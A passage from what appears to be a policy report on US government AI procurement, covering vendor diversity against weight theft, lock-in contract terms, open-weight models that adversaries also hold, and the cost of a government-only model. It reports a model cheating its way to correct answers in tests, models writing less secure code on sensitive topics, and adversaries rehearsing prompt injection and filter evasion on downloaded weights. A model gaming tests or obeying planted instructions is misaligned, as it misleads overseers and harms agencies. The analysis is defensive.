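| 100% | 3.4 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 82.2 | 82.2 |

These figures probably make the spread arrangement look better than it is. They are based on the assumption that an attack that also works on a second vendor's model is no more likely than any other to work on the third, but the most general attacks will tend to work on both.

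Thieves may also ignore companies that don't supply the government. In that case, the single-vendor figures stay at 5% and 28.8 regardless of t, and spreading causes more squared harm than using a single vendor once t exceeds about 30%. Some of the transfer rates that Dziemian and colleagues measured are well below 30% and others are well above it, depending on which model the attack came from, so an agency's own tests could change the decision.

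Two other assumptions matter as much. The first is that thefts are independent. If all three vendors keep their weights on the same cloud, and there is a 1% chance each year of a break-in that exposes all three sets, the chance of all three sets being stolen at once rises from 0.0125% to about 1%, roughly 80 times as high.

The other assumption is that a theft is equally likely at every vendor and under every arrangement. Supporters of a single vendor would reply that concentrated vetting lowers the risk. A single vendor would need a yearly theft risk of about 1.8%, instead of 5%, to match the spread arrangement's squared harm of 10.6 with no transfer. Government vetting might achieve some of that reduction, but a company that supplied every agency would also be a more attractive target.

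### What US rules and practice require

The US rules address lock-in, which is when changing supplier costs so much that the customer stays. They also address portability, the ability to move data and custom work to another supplier. A memorandum from the White House (2024) required agencies to take steps to prevent lock-in. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced it with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to extensions of older contracts.

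OMB recommends that agencies check for lock-in during product demonstrations, before they choose a vendor. The contract must include terms that protect against it, such as requirements for portable data and models, help transferring knowledge, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. Once an agency decides not to renew, it should arrange the transfer of its data and any products derived from that data. OMB also suggests giving credit to vendors that avoid bulk pricing, minimum spending and exclusive discounts, which are some of the ways a single vendor would offer a lower price.

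The memorandum doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems. It also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. It therefore doesn't protect much of the work in which models read material written by foreign governments.

In September 2026, GSA issued a contract clause with more specific terms for the large language models it buys. The clause is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports an effective date of October 19, though contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting vendor terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the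 law firm Wiley.

Several of its terms would help an agency that needed to leave a vendor:

- The government can suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems.
- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
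- The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. An agency could use this right to repeat its transfer tests.
- If the agency ends a contract because the vendor broke it, the vendor owes no more than 25% of the order's value towards the cost of removing the system.

The trial period is for the same vendor's next model, so it doesn't help an agency test a competitor's model. It is also weaker when the agency buys through a reseller. If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*).

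An early draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required tools for exporting an agency's data in open formats, with enough structure for another system to rebuild it. The draft also let the agency and the vendor revise that requirement for a particular order, so a buyer should check the wording of its own order. Zava notes that the final clause requires contractors to delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, when a contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion leaves fewer copies to steal, but the agency has to export what it needs before then. The agency can use its training examples, prompts and test cases with any model, so they are worth more than the fine-tuned weights, which would be little use with another developer's model.

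DoD's approach is visible mainly in what it buys. It has moved from one model on its classified systems to several, and GenAI.mil, like GSA's USAi, lets each user choose among models from different developers. Both platforms serve the goals that Michael described. But if staff use every available model for material from outside, they come close to the arrangement in which the theft of any one model exposes everyone.

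The OMB and GSA terms apply to each contract separately. All 24 agencies could negotiate excellent portability terms and still choose the same vendor, because each agency's contract protects only that agency's freedom to leave.

### A decision procedure by type of system

prue proposes stricter diversity requirements for more critical uses of AI. An agency can apply the idea to each of its systems in this order:

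1. Establish what the system reads, what it can do without approval, and what would happen if it stopped for a week.
2. Find the closest type of system in the table below.
3. Rule out any model that performs much worse in attack tests on the agency's own work.
4. Among the remaining models, prefer one that fewer agencies with similar work already use.
5. Keep the standby accredited and tested, but don't connect it to incoming material. A theft of its weights then exposes nothing until the agency switches it on.

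| Type of system | Models in regular use | Standby from another vendor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that reads only what staff write | One or several, chosen on price and quality | Optional | An outsider has no easy way to plant text |
| Sorting or summarising outsiders' material, with an official's approval | One per agency, with similar agencies on different vendors | Yes | A theft exposes fewer agencies at once |
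| Acting on outsiders' material without approval | One to act, and another vendor's model to check it if attacks rarely carry over | Yes, or return the work to staff | An attacker has to mislead both models |
| Work that must not stop, such as paying benefits | One | Yes, on a different cloud, with regular practice in switching | An outage or withdrawal may be likelier than a theft |
| Classified analysis | One per mission, with missions divided among vendors, and a second for the most serious judgements | Yes, already installed on the classified network | An adversary may have written the source material |

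An agency can do most of this alone, but it can't spread vendors across the government. That takes someone who knows which models every agency uses. For civilian agencies, OMB is the obvious choice because it already collects the inventories. It could set a limit, such as allowing no model family to run more than half of the systems that read outsiders' material. A strict limit would force some agencies to use weaker models, so OMB would need to allow exceptions where attack tests showed a large gap between models. With four main developers in the US record and an OMB policy of buying American AI where possible, the limit couldn't realistically go below a quarter.

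## Using open-weight models that adversaries also hold

An agency can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, as an alternative to the four main developers' commercial services. A foreign intelligence service can download the same weights on the day of release and spend months looking for wording that misleads the model, so the agency has to plan for such attacks before it puts the model into use.

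### Designing for known weights

Suppose an intelligence office uses a downloaded model to translate and summarise intercepted letters, some of them written by a government that has the same weights. The office can't stop that government from testing attacks on its own copy, but it can control what reaches the office's model, what that model can do, and what checks its answers.

Restricting what the model reads is the best defense when the office can do it, because an adversary who can't get text to the model gains nothing from practicing on its own copy. But the office wants the model to summarize intercepted letters, so it can't exclude them. It can still process each letter in a separate session, so that an instruction planted in one cannot alter the summary of another.

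Restricting what the model can do is therefore more valuable when adversaries hold the same model, since a model that only returns text can't delete a record or send a file, however well the planted text is worded. The surrounding software has to enforce this limit, because a system prompt telling the model not to delete records is only text, and adversaries can practise overriding it on their own copy. Models also break instructions without any attacker. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did so in some tests by the security company Irregular.

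Checks outside the model vary in value. If a benefits agency's software pays only into accounts already on file, an adversary who knows the rule still gains nothing by rewording a letter. A filter that is itself a language model is less reliable. Some of these filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, can also be downloaded, so an adversary can test attacks against the filter and the model together. The chance that a human check catches an adversary depends on how many attempts the adversary makes. An analyst who compares one summary in ten with the original, and always spots an omission when doing so, has a 10% chance of catching a single planted letter but a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten.

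Private fine-tuning gives the agency weights that the adversary doesn't have, but it is the weakest of these measures on its own. Most attacks designed to survive fine-tuning did so in tests by Tan and colleagues. Fine-tuning also creates a new file that someone could steal.

### Where governments use open models

The Defense Department's May 2026 agreements for classified networks included suppliers of open models. Under Secretary Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. NVIDIA's agreement covers its open Nemotron models, which support agents, according to To Vima. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, described Reflection as a startup that makes open-source models. Reflection had not publicly released one by July. Both companies may deploy at IL6 and the higher IL7, according to Washington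 Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026).

Contractors had been using open models before that. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. A year later, Wired reported that the translation company Lilt had used Llama and Google's Gemma in software that analyses foreign intelligence on isolated government servers. It also reported that the Army and Air Force were about to test an offline assistant that EdgeRunner AI had built on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

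China's military has worked with some of the same models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to process intelligence and support operational decisions. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes more recent evidence from Chinese military tenders, which two US House committees examined. The committees found that major American companies use some of the same model families.

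| Model | User | Network | Task | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (US) | US Defense Department | IL6 and IL7 | Running agents | An agreement to deploy |
| Nemotron, through Palantir | US agencies | Isolated networks | Not specified | A company's announced plan |
| Reflection's models (US) | US Defense Department | IL6 and IL7 | Not specified | An agreement to deploy |
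| Llama and Gemma (US) | Lilt, for the US military | Isolated government servers | Translating and analysing foreign intelligence | Reported use |
| gpt-oss (US) | US Army and Air Force | Offline devices | Assistant for military staff | Planned tests |
| Mistral's models (France) | French armed forces | Infrastructure under French control | General military work | A framework agreement, announced in January 2026 |
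| DeepSeek (China) | People's Liberation Army | Cyber training site | Training | A July 2026 tender |
| Models from four Chinese developers | Chinese military | A network cut off from the internet | Not specified | A project's requirements |
| Llama 2 (US) | Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army | Research system | Processing intelligence | A published paper |

NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* is the source for the Palantir plan. Mistral publishes the weights of only some models, so its agreement does not establish that French forces run open ones. The public record contains many agreements and plans but very little about how well the models have performed.

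Even less is known about the use of Chinese models in US agencies. According to SecurityWeek, some federal agencies and several states had banned DeepSeek on government devices by mid-2025, but nobody knew how much AI from adversary countries federal offices were using.

### What an agency gains, and what it takes on

An agency that holds a copy of an open-weight model can run it on a ship or in a bunker with no outside connection, and the supplier cannot change that copy or switch it off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this dependability among the benefits of open-weight models, along with private hosting and adaptation to particular tasks. An agency with a downloaded model would have kept working in June 2026, when Anthropic temporarily withdrew two of its models.

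Having the current version of an open-weight model does not guarantee an agency access to the next one. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. An agency that had built its work around one could then have to choose between keeping an ageing model and making a costly switch to another.

Open weights also allow inspection. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted by TechSpot, has said that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in that view, but there is a good argument for it. An agency's security team can use the weights to search for wording that misleads the model, as an adversary would, and find some weaknesses first, which customers of a closed model usually can't do. University researchers can do the same and publish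 what they find.

Nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in a model by reading its weights, which can number a trillion. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A tester who never mentioned those topics would have missed the drop in security.

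The origin of a model can be unclear too. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. An agency might therefore buy an American product without knowing that its model was built on a Chinese one.

Another objection is that anyone can remove a downloaded model's trained refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's protections even without changing the weights. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also warned that people who run open models themselves can bypass the protections. This makes attackers more capable, but removing the refusals from a private copy does not change the agency's copy. The agency's more immediate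 problem is that it must buy or build its own filters and monitors. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and attack testing among the responsibilities of whoever runs the model.

The developer of a free model also normally has no contract with the agency and no duty to warn it of flaws. The think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that CISA issue security alerts about such systems. This would give agencies official warnings about Chinese systems, but not about American or European open models.

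### What official evaluations found

The most detailed recent US evaluation of an open model is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as an agency would. It judged GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The gap with the best closed models depended heavily on the task:

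| Test (score out of 100) | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

An agency that mostly needs answers to technical questions might lose little by choosing GLM-5.2, while one that needs long programming work would lose a lot. All sides have released newer models since, so these scores are a better guide to how the gap varies by task than to its current size.

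CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against agents, more closely reflect the risk of planted text. The testers gave each model simulated emails, calendar entries and documents containing hostile instructions. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. It did much better than DeepSeek's models did in 2025, when CAISI found them far more susceptible to hijacking than leading US models.

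These results could mislead an agency in two ways. CAISI tested the closed models with their outside safeguards switched on, so some of their advantage may come from filters that an agency could add to an open model. CAISI also does not say that its automated system used the weights, and an intelligence service that used them might find attacks that the test missed.

Official testers have looked most closely at whether open models can help attackers break into computers. UK AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones at this by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, but it used different tests, so the two figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

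*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot AI's model in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-guarded agency would be harder to break into. These figures help an agency judge what attackers can do with a free model, but they don't measure how well the same model would summarise letters.

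Open models were also cheaper at advertised prices. UK AISI estimated that a long run of such an attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agency running a model on a classified network would have to buy or rent its own hardware, so its costs could be different.

### What the House chairs would bar

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the spread of these models to that of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove that equipment from American networks.

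The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from government systems and from contractors' work for the government, with waivers only in limited cases, according to Bot Mutiny. They would also exclude these models from the riskiest jobs in critical infrastructure. The recommendations are not yet binding. The report makes 12 in all, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, and an AI bill of materials, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

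Most of the evidence on the use of Chinese models comes from three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Chinese one. DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families into more than trivial use. It estimated that replacing one of them could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately. These cases do not show how much federal agencies depend on Chinese models, but they suggest how a ban could catch agencies unprepared. A contractor might write government software with a tool like Cursor without knowing which model the tool uses, so an agency would need the bill of materials to enforce the ban.

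A ban on Chinese models would address hidden behaviour and dependence on Chinese suppliers. It would not stop an adversary from studying an agency's model, because anyone can download American open weights too. It also would not stop attackers from using Chinese models. The chairmen's foreword describes breaches at several South Korean banks by someone using a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Agencies would also have fewer capable models to choose from. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen want the federal government to give American developers access to its computing resources and to direct agencies to use those developers' models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The American models the article names are NVIDIA's Nemotron, Meta's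 Muse Glimmer and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

Other proposals are narrower or easier to defend in court. A 2025 bill would have banned federal use of adversaries' AI but allowed exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Testers such as CAISI would need such an exception to keep evaluating Chinese models. A Brookings analyst quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* said a ban on everyone's use could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. That analyst and one from CNAS suggested procurement rules that discourage government suppliers from using Chinese models.

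### Whether assumed exposure makes a system safer

Some people argue that open weights are safer because everyone assumes that adversaries have them and takes precautions. An agency with a closed model may rely on secrecy, skip those precautions and never learn that someone has stolen the weights.

The comparison below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that an adversary gets each model to read 100 planted documents, and that the precautions described above stop three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise work. It also assumes that the closed model is somewhat harder to mislead, as CAISI's hijacking tests suggest.

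| | Open model | Closed model, still secret | Closed model, stolen unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can study the weights | Anyone | The developer and those it trusts | The thief as well |
| Who might warn of a weakness | Outside researchers, though nobody has to | The developer or its testers | The same people, who don't know about the thief |
| What the agency believes about secrecy | There is none, correctly | The weights are secret, correctly | The weights are secret, wrongly |
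| Successful attacks without precautions | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| Successful attacks with precautions | 10 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

An agency that takes precautions only with an open model faces a choice between 10 successful attacks with the open model and either 2 or 30 with the closed one. If p is the chance that someone already has the closed weights, the two are equally safe when:

2 × (1 − p) + 30 × p = 10

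This gives a p of about 29%, above which the open model is safer for this agency. At the invented theft rate of 5% a year used earlier to compare vendors, p would pass 29% in the seventh year, long after most agencies would have replaced the model. It could pass 29% much sooner if a leading intelligence service had made the developer a priority target.

But an agency can take the same precautions with a closed model. It then faces at most 7.5 successful attacks, even if the model is stolen, compared with 10 for the open model. In this example, the safety comes from the precautions rather than from publishing the weights.

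Openness could still help if outside researchers found weaknesses that the agency or the developer then fixed. Suppose this halved the open model's figures, to 20 without precautions and 5 with them. If both models were used with precautions, the open one would be safer once the chance of an undetected theft exceeded about 64%. The argument for open weights therefore requires evidence that wide testing makes a model substantially harder to mislead. CAISI's results don't provide it, since the closed models resisted attacks for longer.

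### When to choose an open model

An agency should choose an open-weight model for regular use if all of these conditions hold:

1. The work needs something that the available closed models can't offer, such as a copy that runs without the vendor, a version that stays unchanged for years, or full access for the agency's own testers.
2. The model performs well enough on the agency's own documents.
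3. A security team has attacked the complete system using the weights, and the agency could detect and reverse the worst result.
4. The agency or a contractor has the staff to run the filters and logs, follow published research on the model, and install a replacement.
5. The agency knows which base model it is getting and who trained it, and the law and its contracts allow it.

If the fourth condition fails, a closed model with a vendor responsible for maintaining it is usually the better choice, with the same limits on what it may read and do. An open model that isn't good enough for daily work may still be a good backup. The agency can keep the file on a classified network at little cost, and no supplier can withdraw it when the main model fails.

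## Building or commissioning a model only the government holds

An agency that runs an open-weight model has to plan for adversaries who hold the same weights. A government could instead use a model that nobody outside it holds, so attackers would have no public weights to study and no public chatbot to practise on. Several governments have projects that sound like this, but most rely on weights that also exist elsewhere.

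### Who else holds the weights

People use terms such as "government AI" or "sovereign AI" for four different arrangements. Training a model from scratch means starting from random weights instead of another model's trained weights.

| Arrangement | Are the same weights outside government? | Is a close relative outside government? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on an isolated government network | Usually, at the developer and wherever it serves other customers | Yes |
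| Commercial model fine-tuned on government data | Only if the developer or a contractor keeps a copy | Yes, the base model |
| Model a vendor trains from scratch for government alone | At the vendor, unless it trains on government machines and keeps no copy | Only if the vendor reuses the weights in another product |
| Model a government trains itself | Only if the government releases them or someone leaks them | Only if the government started from an existing model or shared its own |

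There is no confirmed public example of a vendor training a frontier model from scratch for a government alone.

### Commercial models on isolated networks

Most classified AI in the public record is a commercial model on an isolated network. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in May 2024. Claude followed late that year and was long the only large language model publicly known to run on DoD's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

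In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Researchers at all three US nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. OpenAI was selling o3 to the public at the time, and the laboratory did not mention a special version. Anyone who stole o3 from OpenAI would therefore probably have had the same model the weapons scientists were using.

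Running AI models on isolated government networks is expensive even when the models aren't exclusive to the government. By May 2026 the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those networks lacked the necessary Nvidia chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips, which still needed Congress's consent, and was redirecting another $800 million in the meantime. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos partly because it could run on older chips. All this money is for running models that companies have already trained, so an exclusive model would cost extra.

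Officials' wording can make commercial models deployed in government environments sound like government models. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* reported that DoD was working to develop alternatives to Claude. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* has a fuller quotation from the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who spoke of putting several models into "government-owned environments". The government would own the environments, but the models that replaced Claude came from OpenAI and xAI.

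### Training on classified data

DoD has also discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The department would still own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. The Decoder adds that the department planned to try unclassified data first. The department has not announced a finished model.

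Training a public base model on surveillance reports would make its theft more damaging, because the model can sometimes repeat parts of them. A thief could recover some secrets from the weights, and so could staff cleared to use the model but not to read the reports. Attackers could also still practise on the public base model. An agency could therefore be worse off than if it used an unmodified commercial model.

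An agency can avoid much of this by leaving the documents in a database and having the software fetch the relevant ones for each question. The database can then check each user's clearance, and the weights stay free of secrets.

### What governments have built

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes NIPRGPT, despite its name, as a platform through which staff used a language model and searched documents. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched it in June 2024, and the Air Force closed it on December 31, 2025, to make way for GenAI.mil. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had been a "pathfinder" for showing the value of generative AI. Government ownership did not protect users from an abrupt change of product. DefenseScoop reported that they lost their chat histories and that the Air Force gave them no tool for exporting their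 work.

The Marine Corps also moved to GenAI.mil, while the Army kept its CamoGPT platform and the Coast Guard kept improving its own, Ask Hamilton, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The CamoGPT team hoped to develop a language model that could handle the Army's acronyms and doctrine. The team had three service members and five contractors, according to a U.S. Army article. That is enough people to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a frontier one.

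AuroraGPT, from Argonne National Laboratory, is a better example of a model that a government laboratory trained itself. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes adapting the design of Meta's Llama 3 to the laboratory's supercomputer and training the result on 2 trillion tokens. That model has 7 billion weights, and the project's plans include models with 400 billion or more. By May 2026 Argonne was offering AuroraGPT to scientists alongside open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire. Argonne built it for scientific research and did not aim to keep it secret.

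Judging by its public plans, the Department of Energy's larger AI program, the Genesis Mission, is not building an exclusive frontier model either. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes planned frontier models "tuned" for the department and its nuclear security agency, and agents that run on American companies' models. The program will also produce a model called Genesis-Science-1 with the company Arcee, but the Department of Energy (2026) plans to publish the model's weights. The nuclear security agency's share of the work includes classified AI development, which could include an unannounced exclusive model.

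National models abroad mostly aim at independence from foreign suppliers. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion weights that anyone may download. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model. It eliminated Naver Cloud the following January after finding that the company's entry used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Several of the other teams have published their weights. France's agreement with Mistral gives its armed forces a domestic supplier, but Mistral also has other customers. These projects could keep a government's AI running if an American company withdrew its service, but they do little to stop an adversary from studying the model.

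### What exclusivity would cost

A common rule of thumb for the calculations in a training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For the 7-billion-weight AuroraGPT, this gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A thousand rented chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in about two and a half days. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $175,000. The computing for a small exclusive model is therefore cheap, though the staff and data cost more.

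The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to outside estimates, and the largest runs today are probably bigger. The Genesis Mission's Lux and Equinox machines have about 10,000 chips each, which Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, calls modest. If each chip sustained 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one such machine would need 21 months to complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about two months, leaving the rest of the year for the experiments that precede a successful run.

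The table estimates the yearly cost of that larger cluster and its staff. The prices are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for 2026.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 100,000 chips at $50,000 each, lasting four years | $1.25 billion |
| Building and power supply | $2.4 billion, spread over 15 years | $160 million |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts at $80 per megawatt-hour | $140 million |
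| Staff | 500 people at $600,000 each | $300 million |
| Total | | $1.85 billion |

The total leaves out licensed data, protection against foreign spies, and the chips to run the finished model on classified networks. Chips are the largest expense, so doubling their price would add $1.25 billion a year, while doubling every salary would add $300 million. But salaries may be the harder problem for a government. Most US federal staff can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, though the contractors who run the national laboratories can pay more.

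The Department of Energy announced $320 million for Genesis in December 2025 and $293 million in March 2026, which together would cover about four months of the example budget. Lockwood believes most of this was existing money under a new name.

The US government owns a lot of computing power. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the combined peak of the Energy Department's supercomputers at more than 4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second, drawing about 230 megawatts. If training ran at a twentieth of that peak, together they could complete the frontier run in about a month. The department would have to suspend its other computing, and it would be hard to use the machines for a single run because they are spread over several sites.

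The government would also have to keep paying, because models age quickly. In March 2026, insiders told Axios that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could need months to come close to Claude for military work. Six months later, according to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Maven's users preferred ChatGPT. If the government trained a new model every year and took six months to test and accredit it, staff would always be using a model between 6 and 18 months old. If Congress skipped one year's funding, the model would be 30 months old by the time its replacement arrived.

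### The case for a public model

The fullest argument for government-built AI is Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They use "public AI" to mean data centres, data and models that the government owns and runs alongside private ones, and rules for private AI companies like those for railways and telephone networks. One such rule would stop a company that controls essential infrastructure from favouring its own products over those of competitors that depend on that infrastructure. They do not ask for the weights to be secret, so their argument only partly supports a model that only the government holds.

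Proponents argue mainly that a government-only model would provide independence. A government that relies on a few companies can lose a service because an executive disagrees with its policy, and proponents cite Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink coverage for a Ukrainian attack. The 2026 dispute between DoD and Anthropic fits this concern, whichever side was right about the contract. A working model of its own would also strengthen the government's position with vendors, since it could do the work itself if their price or terms were bad. Staff who have trained a model are also better at judging vendors' claims about models.

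Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that the government is generally good at guarding dangerous things, including nuclear weapons, cyber weapons and disease samples. Of these, cyber weapons are the most like a model, because both are files that a thief can copy, and the government's record of guarding them weakens the argument. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and other attackers used one of them in the worldwide WannaCry attack. Nuclear material is easier to guard because it is physical and detectable, and its owner can tell when some is missing.

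Critics say that government is too slow and the cost too high. Proponents respond by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, the internet and Operation Warp Speed. These examples show that the US government can build difficult things quickly when it decides to. But the bomb and the moon landing only had to be achieved once, whereas a frontier model needs replacing every year or so. Warp Speed paid private companies to make vaccines, which is closer to commissioning a model than to training one. Soviet spies also copied the Manhattan Project's designs, even though it was among the most secret programs of its time.

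Toh and Mullins make a more limited case, that the government should rebuild its own capacity, starting with the systems that hold and organise battlefield data, and accept the inefficiency and early costs of doing so. They point out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, yet Palantir owns it. A department that owned such a platform could change the model inside it more easily, for far less than the price of training a model. This would help after a theft even if every model on the platform was commercial.

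The strongest security argument for exclusivity, which none of these writers makes, is that an exclusive model has no public service for attackers to practise on. Attackers can practise on a commercial model without stealing anything. Until they stole the exclusive model, they would have to rely on general-purpose wording that works on many models, so exclusivity would remove only some of this risk.

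### The case against

A government model would probably be less capable than the best commercial ones. If it lagged a year behind them, some staff might take unclassified work to outside services, where the agency has no logs and no control over what the model reads.

Fewer outsiders would test a model that only the government holds. A classified model could not go through an open attack competition, as commercial models have. Only people with clearances and access to a secure site could test it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* reports that small companies and universities need years, and often more money than they have, to set up such a site. A government could lend testers an unclassified copy, but it would then have to guard that copy too.

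Security would also cost more per user. Suppose protecting a model's weights against a leading intelligence service costs $200 million a year. A developer with 20 million paying customers could cover that by charging each of them $10 a year, but for a government model used by 20,000 analysts, it would come to $10,000 per analyst. A government might still pay, but agencies often cut security budgets when nothing seems to be going wrong.

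Finally, foreign spies would know to concentrate on an exclusive model, because every copy would serve government work and any copy they stole would matter. If the developers had trained it on classified data, the model file would be worth stealing even to someone who never planned an attack with it.

### Whether exclusivity moves the single point of failure

If every agency used one exclusive model, the government would have as complete a monoculture as if it bought from one vendor. As in the earlier example of 24 agencies, this could do more harm on average than dividing three vendors' models among the agencies, unless the exclusive model was much less likely to be stolen. Having fewer copies and no public service would reduce the risk of theft, but the model's value to spies would increase it, and nobody has evidence on which effect is larger.

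A frontier-scale exclusive model is affordable per person only if the government uses it almost everywhere, which recreates the single point of failure the model was meant to remove. Spread over three million DoD users, the example budget of $1.85 billion comes to about $620 each, close to the price of a commercial business subscription. For 20,000 analysts, it comes to $92,500 each.

Small models largely avoid this problem. In DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI*, Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that national security agencies had focused too narrowly on frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to build and are hard to install on the government's patchwork of networks. Corrigan was writing about innovation, but the point also applies to theft. A government could train several small models from separate starting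 points and use each for one mission, so that stealing one would reveal less about the others.

### Missions that could justify the cost

The best candidate is a small model that screens incoming text before a commercial model reads it. An intelligence office could train one to look for planted instructions in intercepted letters and never offer it to the public. Someone who stole the commercial model's weights could refine a paragraph until it fooled that model and still not know whether it would pass the screen. The screening model has only one task, so it could be close to AuroraGPT in size, and the office could replace it often.

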